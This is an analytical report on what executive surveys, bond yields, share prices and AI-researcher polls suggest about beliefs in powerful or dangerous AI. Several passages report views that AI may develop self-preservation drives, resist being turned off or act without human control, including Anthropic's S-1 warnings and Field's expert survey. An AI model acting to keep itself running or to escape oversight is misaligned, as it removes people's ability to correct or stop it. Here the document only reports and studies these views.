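Executives largely decide how quickly their companies adopt AI, and most expect it to make no difference to their own company's productivity over the next three years. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

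This is much better evidence than most business polls. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia run the four panels and try to match the mix of companies in each country. The American and British panels don't pay respondents, and recruiters phone them to confirm who they are. In paid online surveys of such hard-to-reach groups, up to 80% of respondents may be impostors, according to a study that Yotzov and colleagues cite.

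Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used some kind of AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text, at 41% of firms, but they also counted robots and self-driving vehicles as AI. The US Census Bureau found 18% of American businesses using AI in December 2025, while the consulting firm McKinsey put the share of organizations at 88%. One reason the figures differ is that Yotzov and colleagues gave companies with more employees more weight in three of the four countries, and large companies use AI more.

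The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average. Twenty-eight percent didn't use it at work at all, 41% used it for up to an hour a week, and 7% used it for more than five hours.

Over the previous three years, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their company's productivity, and more than 90% said it had not changed the number of employees. (The National Bureau of Economic Research's web page for the paper still has an older abstract, with "over 80%" for both.) The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. For the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a larger gain in productivity (2.3%) and a larger cut in employment (1.2%).

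### What the average hides

The 1.4% is an average, not what a typical executive expects. Respondents chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues calculated the average by giving each answer a value. The share expecting a fall in productivity is what remains after subtracting the other three shares.

| Expected effect of AI on productivity over three years | Share of firms (%) | Value used in the average (%) |
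| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise of more than 5% | 12 | +7.5 |
| Rise of less than 5% | 25 | +2.5 |
| No effect | 60 | 0 |
| Fall | about 3 | −2.5 or −7.5 |

The two groups of optimists contribute 0.12 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 2.5, or about 1.5 points, to the mean, and the few pessimists lower it to roughly 1.4. Most executives expect no change, so the median answer is zero. The 37% who expect a gain predict about 4% on average, well above the overall mean.

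The highest answer option also limits the average, because an executive who expects a 6% gain and one who expects productivity to double both count as 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred expected productivity to double, counting those firms at 100% instead of 7.5% would raise the average by 0.9 points, to about 2.3%. Nobody can tell from the published answers whether such firms exist.

The employment figure combines firms with different expectations. Twenty-six percent expect AI to reduce their staff, 63% expect no effect, and the remaining 11% or so expect to employ more people. Among British firms that expect cuts, about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which is harder for the public to notice than layoffs.

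Employees are more hopeful about jobs than executives are. In December 2025, the same researchers asked the same questions of about 3,000 American workers, who expected AI to increase employment at their firm by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) compares these figures with those of American executives, which is fairer than comparing them with the four-country average in its abstract. The workers expected less than half the productivity gain that the executives did. Most Americans in national polls, unlike these workers, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The difference may arise because people tend to expect AI to affect others more than themselves.

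### Gains that don't appear in revenue

A second survey from the same months gives larger estimates. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American companies. On average, they said AI had raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain a second way, from executives' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment. By that method, productivity rose by only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They think the difference probably arises because better work takes time to bring in more revenue. Executives could also be overestimating the gain, or the time AI saves might not produce anything customers pay for. For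 example, an insurer whose staff write letters twice as fast won't sell more policies as a result.

Companies' spending on AI is consistent with modest expectations. The median company in the sample had 118 employees, and the median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000. A company with both figures would spend about $300 per employee. The mean was $8.3 million because a few very large companies spend far more. Of the companies that had not invested in AI, 42% said the technology was too immature. After weighting the sample to resemble the economy, Baslandze and colleagues found that executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

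Estimates of past gains have risen since then. In November 2026, the Bank of England reported that firms on its panel credited AI with a productivity gain of around 0.5% over three years, according to *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). About a year earlier, British firms on the same panel had reported less than 0.3% in the study by Yotzov and colleagues. The Bank still describes the AI-driven rise in productivity growth as "modest".

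### What a three-year question can reveal

An executive could forecast no effect by early 2029 either because they expect superintelligence to transform the world later, in 2035, or because they think it would change nothing. These surveys therefore can't directly measure whether executives believe that intelligence is powerful.

An executive who thinks AI might bring enormous change within three years could still give a modest answer. Suppose the executive sees a 10% chance that AI doubles the company's productivity and otherwise expects a 1% gain. The probability-weighted average is 10.9%, well within the range of the highest answer option. But people who are asked what they expect often report the most likely outcome. This executive would then choose "less than 5%", which the researchers would record as 2.5%.

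Asking executives about their own company can also hide what they expect for their industry, since they may think new competitors will use AI to transform it while their own company changes slowly. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their samples leave out firms that don't exist yet. If startups with ten employees and thousands of AI agents took over the insurance business, the gains would be at the startups, and executives at old insurers might have been right to forecast that AI would do little for their companies' productivity.

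Very few of these executives can think AI is likely to do most of their company's work by 2029, since only 12% expect productivity to rise by more than 5%, and only 8% expect to cut more than 5% of their staff. They think either that such AI won't arrive in time or that their companies will be slow to use it.

Yotzov and colleagues show that companies whose executives predict faster growth in sales or staff tend to grow faster over the following year. This is a good reason to trust executives about ordinary business conditions, but a weaker reason to trust them about AI, which may behave unlike anything they have bought before. Forecasting specialists have also underestimated AI's progress recently.

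It would be better to ask executives, "Suppose that by 2030 AI can do all of your company's office work as well as your staff, at a tenth of the cost. What will your company look like in 2040?" An executive who answered "much the same, with lower costs" would be doubting that intelligence is powerful, but one who answered "it will have gone out of business" would not be.

### Why chief executives keep spending

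Chief executives sound more enthusiastic when consulting firms ask them about AI in general. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 82% of chief executives were more optimistic about AI than a year before. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026, nearly four in five chief executives still called AI spending a top priority for the next three years.

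Executives are spending this money without waiting for AI to pay off. In the autumn of 2025, the accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories, and only 12% said AI had brought both lower costs and higher revenue, as BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) reports. Yet only 6% of the companies in Boston Consulting Group's survey planned to cut back if AI failed to deliver in 2026. The World Economic Forum's article calls this optimism a "survival instinct". A chief executive who doubts the benefits may still invest, because falling behind a competitor would be worse than wasting some money. High spending can therefore come from fear of rivals as well as from a belief that AI is useful, and neither requires believing that intelligence is powerful.

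Executives also use "transformative" loosely. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes a poll of 100 American chief executives by the research company Stagwell, in which they supported AI as "a transformative force". In business, the word can describe a new way of handling customer calls. When organizers of a 2023 meeting at Yale asked chief executives where AI had the greatest potential to transform their business, 31% chose customer service. This was the most popular answer mentioned in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2023).

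### The Yale poll on the destruction of humanity

That meeting also produced the best-known figure on what executives think of AI's dangers. In June 2023, 119 chief executives answered a poll at an online summit run by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management. Egan, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, reports that 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, 8% said five, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

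None of the published answers fits someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity in thirty years, or someone who thinks it could do so within ten but almost certainly won't. Either person had to choose an answer that overstated or understated their worry. The 42% also said what AI *could* do, not what they expected it to do. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes the result more strongly, saying that they expected AI "might" destroy humanity within that time.

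The other answers are hard to reconcile with a simple split between worried and unworried executives. Egan reports that 58% said the potential catastrophe of AI was not overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% thought both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, such as a collapse of the banking system. Chief Executive gives different figures, with 42% saying AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% saying it could not, so one of the two outlets may have reversed the result.

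Only 13% thought AI's potential opportunity was overstated. By the same arithmetic, at least 29% thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years but did not think its opportunity was overstated.

The 42% comes to about 50 people. Even if Sonnenfeld had drawn the 119 at random from all chief executives, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. But he invited them, and they chose to attend. The guests included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, whose companies are much larger than the typical business with a few dozen employees. The event included discussion of AI's opportunities and dangers, and it took place only weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The poll shows that dozens of prominent chief executives were willing to choose an alarming answer at the time, but not what share of all chief executives would.

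Sonnenfeld and Tian report that executives at the summit described many practical uses of AI. Thomas Wilson of the insurer Allstate said his company used it to set prices, detect fraud and value wrecked cars. Peter Orszag, the incoming head of the investment bank Lazard, had tried writing an email with GPT-4 and ended up rewriting most of it. Robert Bradway, who runs the drug company Amgen, said AI was helping to rule out molecules likely to cause problems in patients, but called it "still fantasy" that a computer could come up with a completely new biological pathway. Most of these judgments were about the AI of 2023, so an executive could agree with all of them and still have chosen "ten years" in the poll.

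Later Yale polls asked about AI investment and competition with China. *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) reports that 60% of chief executives at a June 2025 summit disagreed that hype had led to too much investment in AI. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* reports that 73% of those at another gathering that September said American capitalism could compete with China's economy in AI. Neither result shows whether executives have become more or less afraid of AI since 2023.

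At the June 2025 summit, Rob Hornby, co-head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, said that "AGI is just not close" and that AI models weren't ready for long chains of work. He was expressing doubt about what engineers can build soon rather than about how powerful intelligence is.

### AI in company risk lists

Companies also put their fears in writing. Many keep a risk register, an internal list of events that could harm the company, with estimates of how likely and how costly each one is. In the United States, public companies must also describe their main risks in their annual reports. In these reports, companies mostly describe AI as a cyber, legal or competitive risk. Criminals might use it to break into the company's systems, a customer might sue over something a chatbot wrote, or a rival might benefit more from it.

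A company would leave human extinction from AI off its risk register even if every board member feared it, because a register exists so that someone can act on the risks in it. The insurance manager's company can buy better security software, check what its chatbot tells customers and set money aside for lawsuits, but it can't do much by itself to prevent extinction. Investors also wouldn't learn anything useful about one insurer's shares from a risk that would destroy every company at once. The omission therefore doesn't prove that executives reject the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

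Executives also have more immediate worries. In EY's May survey, geopolitical tensions rose to the top of chief executives' list of near-term risks, which also included supply chains, regulation and shortages of skilled staff (EY 2026). The same report quotes a warning by the International Monetary Fund that a "reassessment of expectations" about AI's effect on productivity could weaken economic growth. That risk would come from AI turning out to be less useful than investors hope.

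### The heads of AI companies

The people who run the leading AI companies forecast much larger job losses than other executives do. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Sonnenfeld and Henriques recount. American executives surveyed a few months later expected AI to reduce their own staff by 1.2% over three years. The forecasts cover different periods, and the executives' answers leave out companies that close, but these differences are too small to explain the gap.

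Amodei has also put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at 25%. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and, earlier that year, described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Both men sell AI and believe it is useful, powerful and dangerous.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

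Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the word that comes next a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better prediction. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

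The proposal makes little sense unless intelligence is powerful. If AI far beyond human ability would only write better letters and help customers faster, nobody would need to limit how capable it became. Kaplan objected to the proposal but did not dispute that intelligence is powerful.

Critics have pointed out that such talk may also serve the companies' commercial and political interests, but selection probably explains more of their leaders' agreement than marketing does. Someone who thought superintelligence was absurd would have had little reason to spend years running a company trying to build it. The heads of AI companies have also seen models that nobody outside their companies can use, while most other executives know AI from using a chatbot for an hour or so a week.

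## What asset prices suggest investors believe

The surveys of executives covered only three years and offered a short list of answers, so they could easily miss a small chance of enormous change in the 2030s. Bond prices can reflect that chance, because anyone who buys a 30-year government bond loses money if they misjudge what the world will be like until 2056. Even a 5% chance of something enormous should affect what investors are willing to pay, though they might not mention it in a survey. But a bond price combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about wars, budgets and inflation in a single number, and it gives the most weight to the people with the most money.

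The most useful price here is the long-term real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. The yield on TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, measures this rate fairly directly.

### Why both abundance and extinction should raise interest rates

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they were hopeful or afraid. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be rich in ten years, or if they expect to die before then. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.

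A textbook formula known as the Ramsey rule puts numbers on this:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting.
- *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, which Chow and colleagues include in *ρ*.
- *γ* is the aversion to uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- *g* is the yearly growth in what people consume.

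If *γ* is 1, someone who will be 10% richer next year will value an extra dollar about 10% less then, so they will lend a dollar today only if they get about 10% more back. A 3% chance that everyone will have died by then adds about three percentage points to the return they require.

Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *δ* is zero and *γ* is 1. The real rate is then 3% with 2% growth and 11% with 10% growth. A yearly extinction risk of 3% would add three percentage points to either rate. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as their benchmark for AI that goes well, which would mean a real rate of 31%.

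Investors can't be certain of any of this, so Chow and colleagues also built a model with probabilities. In it, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Then there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. The table shows the effect on the 30-year real rate.

| Investors' chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the real rate |
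| --- | --- |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

In the 45% case, increasing the risk of extinction on arrival from 0% to 100% raises the real interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The rate therefore depends on how big a change investors expect and hardly at all on whether they expect it to be good, so it is a better measure of the belief that AI will be powerful than most survey questions.

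But a low rate could mean either that investors doubt such AI will arrive or that they doubt it would do much. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If *γ* is 1, an investor who agreed would want only about one extra percentage point of interest, even if certain that AI would surpass people at most work by 2030.

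### Growth and interest rates across countries

In a working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries to test the link between expected growth and real interest rates. Where forecasters expected annual growth to be one percentage point higher over the next decade, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. Many countries don't sell such bonds, so for a larger sample they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. In that sample, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

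Expected growth explained between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in interest rates in the first sample and about 1% in the second. When the researchers looked at changes over time instead, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in interest rates on average. At that rate, raising growth from 2% to 10% would add four points to interest rates instead of eight, which would still be easy to notice. All these figures come from ordinary economies, so applying them to 30% growth is a very long extrapolation.

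There is no comparable record for extinction. The best evidence comes from individuals who learned something about their own life expectancy. After a new AIDS therapy allowed people in Malawi to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but they don't show how much a threat to everyone would raise interest rates.

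### Real yields in late 2026

The 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 10-year yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year yield had reached 3.05% by mid-July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced these bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice (2026).

These yields are high by recent standards but far below 11%. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that rates looked nothing like what they would if markets shared the expectations of people in San Francisco. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%. Real yields are therefore good evidence against a widespread belief among investors in explosive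 growth soon, but poor evidence of whether they expect a smaller rise in growth.

AI probably explains only part of the rise in yields since 2022. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports an estimate by strategists at the bank ING that AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly because investors expect more growth. ING considers inflation and budget deficits more important. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was mostly in real rates, which limits how much expected inflation can explain. *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that real yields also jumped after new US tariffs and after the start of the US–Iran war.

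AI companies also raise interest rates by borrowing to build data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (金融界, 2026). But *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) concludes from data on national saving and investment that the main cause of higher yields is the US budget deficit, which is about $1.9 trillion this year, according to the Chinese report. Whatever the borrowing does to rates, a company that borrows to build a data center only has to believe that customers will pay for it, which is a belief that AI is useful.

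The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.45 percentage points between the end of 2022 and July 2026. If AI caused all of that rise, and had no effect on rates before, the model roughly implies that investors see a little over a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If AI caused a fifth of it, the chance would be below 10%. The average expert on the LEAP panel gives a 35% chance that AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2040, but that could happen without 30% growth.

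### Bond yields around AI releases

Deficits and wars also affect bond yields, so one way to isolate the effect of AI is to look at how yields change around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

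Yields fell when AI turned out to be better than expected, though they should have risen if investors reasoned as the Ramsey rule suggests. At some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower six weeks later.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Using the 15 trading days on either side of each release, and correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that the probability of such a large change by chance was about 4%. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%.

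They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. This makes coincidence less likely, but 30 releases is a small sample. One release came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant.

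In the formula, a lower *r* means people expect less growth or a smaller chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points, both of which are strange reactions to faster AI progress.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another explanation, that growth from AI would make government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield on it. Or the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to lose out and save more. Who controls the technology may matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rise around releases of models that anyone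 can download. The bond data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They suggest that AI news matters to bond investors, but not that those investors expect explosive growth.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used a similar method to ask why real rates have risen. They estimate that the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would remain once temporary disturbances fade, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. Budget news explained about 20% of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so AI could still have contributed to the rise in 2026.

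### Reasons to distrust the bond market

Few investors can profit from a bet on extinction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 could bet that interest rates will rise, but this pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money, which wouldn't happen if everyone died overnight.

Chow and colleagues argue that someone who expects extinction soon should borrow now and spend. If there is a 50% chance of extinction within a year, borrowing $10 now and owing $20 in a year is a fair deal, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will have to repay it. Any cheaper loan is a bargain. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and someone who fears extinction may worry about being wrong and having to live with the debt. Many people could therefore be sincerely afraid without much effect on interest rates.

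Markets may also misprice things that have never happened. Chow and colleagues think markets are usually good at processing information. As an example, they cite the economist Armen Alchian, who worked out in 1954 from a 461% rise in lithium producers' shares that the new hydrogen bomb contained lithium. But those traders were pricing a bomb that had already exploded. No investor has traded through explosive economic growth, so none has learned from experience what its early signs look like. An investor who recognizes them ten years early may also run out of money before other investors agree.

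The formula leaves out differences between kinds of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to new products that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, money stays valuable even to the rich, so they have a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise rates in that case, though the risk of extinction still would.

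Uncertainty can also lower interest rates by leading people to save more. Someone who thinks AI might take their job saves more in case it does. People who fear an AI disaster that leaves most of humanity alive but poor have the same reason to save. Low rates are therefore compatible with considerable fear of AI, as long as people fear something short of extinction.

### Why high share prices show expected profit

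High share prices for AI companies mainly show that investors expect those companies to make money. A chipmaker can make large profits because insurers, banks and schools want chatbots. An investor can foresee this while believing, like the insurance manager, that superintelligence is absurd.

Chow and colleagues give several reasons why share prices are a poor measure of belief in transformative AI. Shares would be worthless if everyone died, so fear of that outcome lowers their prices, while hope for a good outcome raises them. A government might seize a company that built such AI, or the company might have promised to give away most of its profits. The company that builds it might not be on the stock market.

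Explosive growth could even lower share prices, because investors would want a higher return on all investments. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $200 to someone who wants a 5% return (10/0.05). Suppose AI doubles the payment to $20 but raises the return investors want to 13%. The share is then worth about $154.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to releases of AI models in the S&P 500 index of large American companies or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Investors may have priced in the releases long before, or fears of competition may have offset higher expected profits at Nvidia. Either way, it is hard to tell from Nvidia's share price what investors learned from these models.

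### What Anthropic tells its investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the document's 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

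Unlike most companies that list AI as a risk, Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Anthropic describes the result partly in business terms, as a greater chance of accidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation.

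A warning in an S-1 filing is weak evidence of what a company believes, because shareholders can sue over a risk that it left out. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating the problem of making AI do what people want as an ordinary one. By Mowshowitz's account, the filing is much more direct about AI's power. Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

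Once Anthropic's shares are trading, their price won't show whether investors believe the warning about extinction, because extinction would destroy every other company too. Taking the warning seriously would not give an investor a reason to prefer Coca-Cola to Anthropic, but it would make them want a higher return before saving money in any form.

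## The same division among AI researchers and public officials

Most investors have never built an AI system, and they don't write the rules for those who do. Surveys don't fit well with the idea that people doubt AI's power or danger only because they know little about it, since AI researchers would then mostly agree with one another. They also don't fit well with the idea that people ignore the danger only because it isn't their job to deal with it, since public officials would then be giving it much more attention.

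Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. The people it lists don't all define catastrophe the same way, but that can hardly explain a thousandfold difference between three experts on the same technology.

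### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, meant to find out what lies behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, safety researchers from a fellowship program in Cambridge, and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Academics made up 66% of the sample, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 86 answers, so probably only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers.

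Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the percentage of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then the average rating in each group.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree (%) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
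| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
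| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to say that researchers should be concerned, and Field calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

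Many respondents don't fit well into either cluster. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Similarly, at least 19% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but that AGI was too far away to worry about.

The two views differ mainly over whether AI is dangerous, and none of the nine statements measures whether people believe intelligence is powerful. But respondents with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner, which suggests they expected a good deal from it.

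### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

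People who knew these ideas were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation).

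Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. But the correlation would look the same if worry came first, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the fear is silly. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who attended a Harvard event on AI's existential risk gave an average 50.5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%.

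Safety researchers learn these terms because they are already concerned, but they explain only part of the pattern. About 26 of Field's respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of those (15%) thought we can always turn AIs off. No safety researcher agreed, since their average rating was 1.3 and the group was so small. If all of them were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed to a little over 20%, still about half the share among respondents unfamiliar with the idea. The survey can't rule out that the others also looked up the idea because they were worried.

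People can also believe in instrumental convergence without knowing the term. At least 14% of respondents expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation even though they knew little or nothing about the concept.

Field tried to directly test the effect of learning by giving each respondent one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading one short text is also a poor substitute for studying a subject.

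### What thousands of AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of the field because it reports a much larger survey, answered by 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents so that people with no special interest would answer too.

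Every respondent estimated the chance of extremely bad results, such as human extinction, if "high-level machine intelligence" were developed. This meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What researchers estimated | Median (%) | Gave at least a 10% chance (%) |
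| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad results, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5 | 38 |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5 | 47 |
| The same, within 100 years | 5 | 41 |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 10 | 51 |

Researchers gave the highest estimates for extinction through loss of control of AI, although extinction from AI by any route must be at least as likely. Naming a particular route seems to have made extinction easier to imagine, so even experts' answers depend on wording. As with the public, the means are much higher than the medians. The mean for extinction or disempowerment without a time limit was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

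These estimates don't come mainly from people who study AI risk. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. Seniority also made little difference. These results are some evidence against the idea that experts are unworried because they haven't studied the subject, although many people choose round numbers like 5%, which can hide differences between groups.

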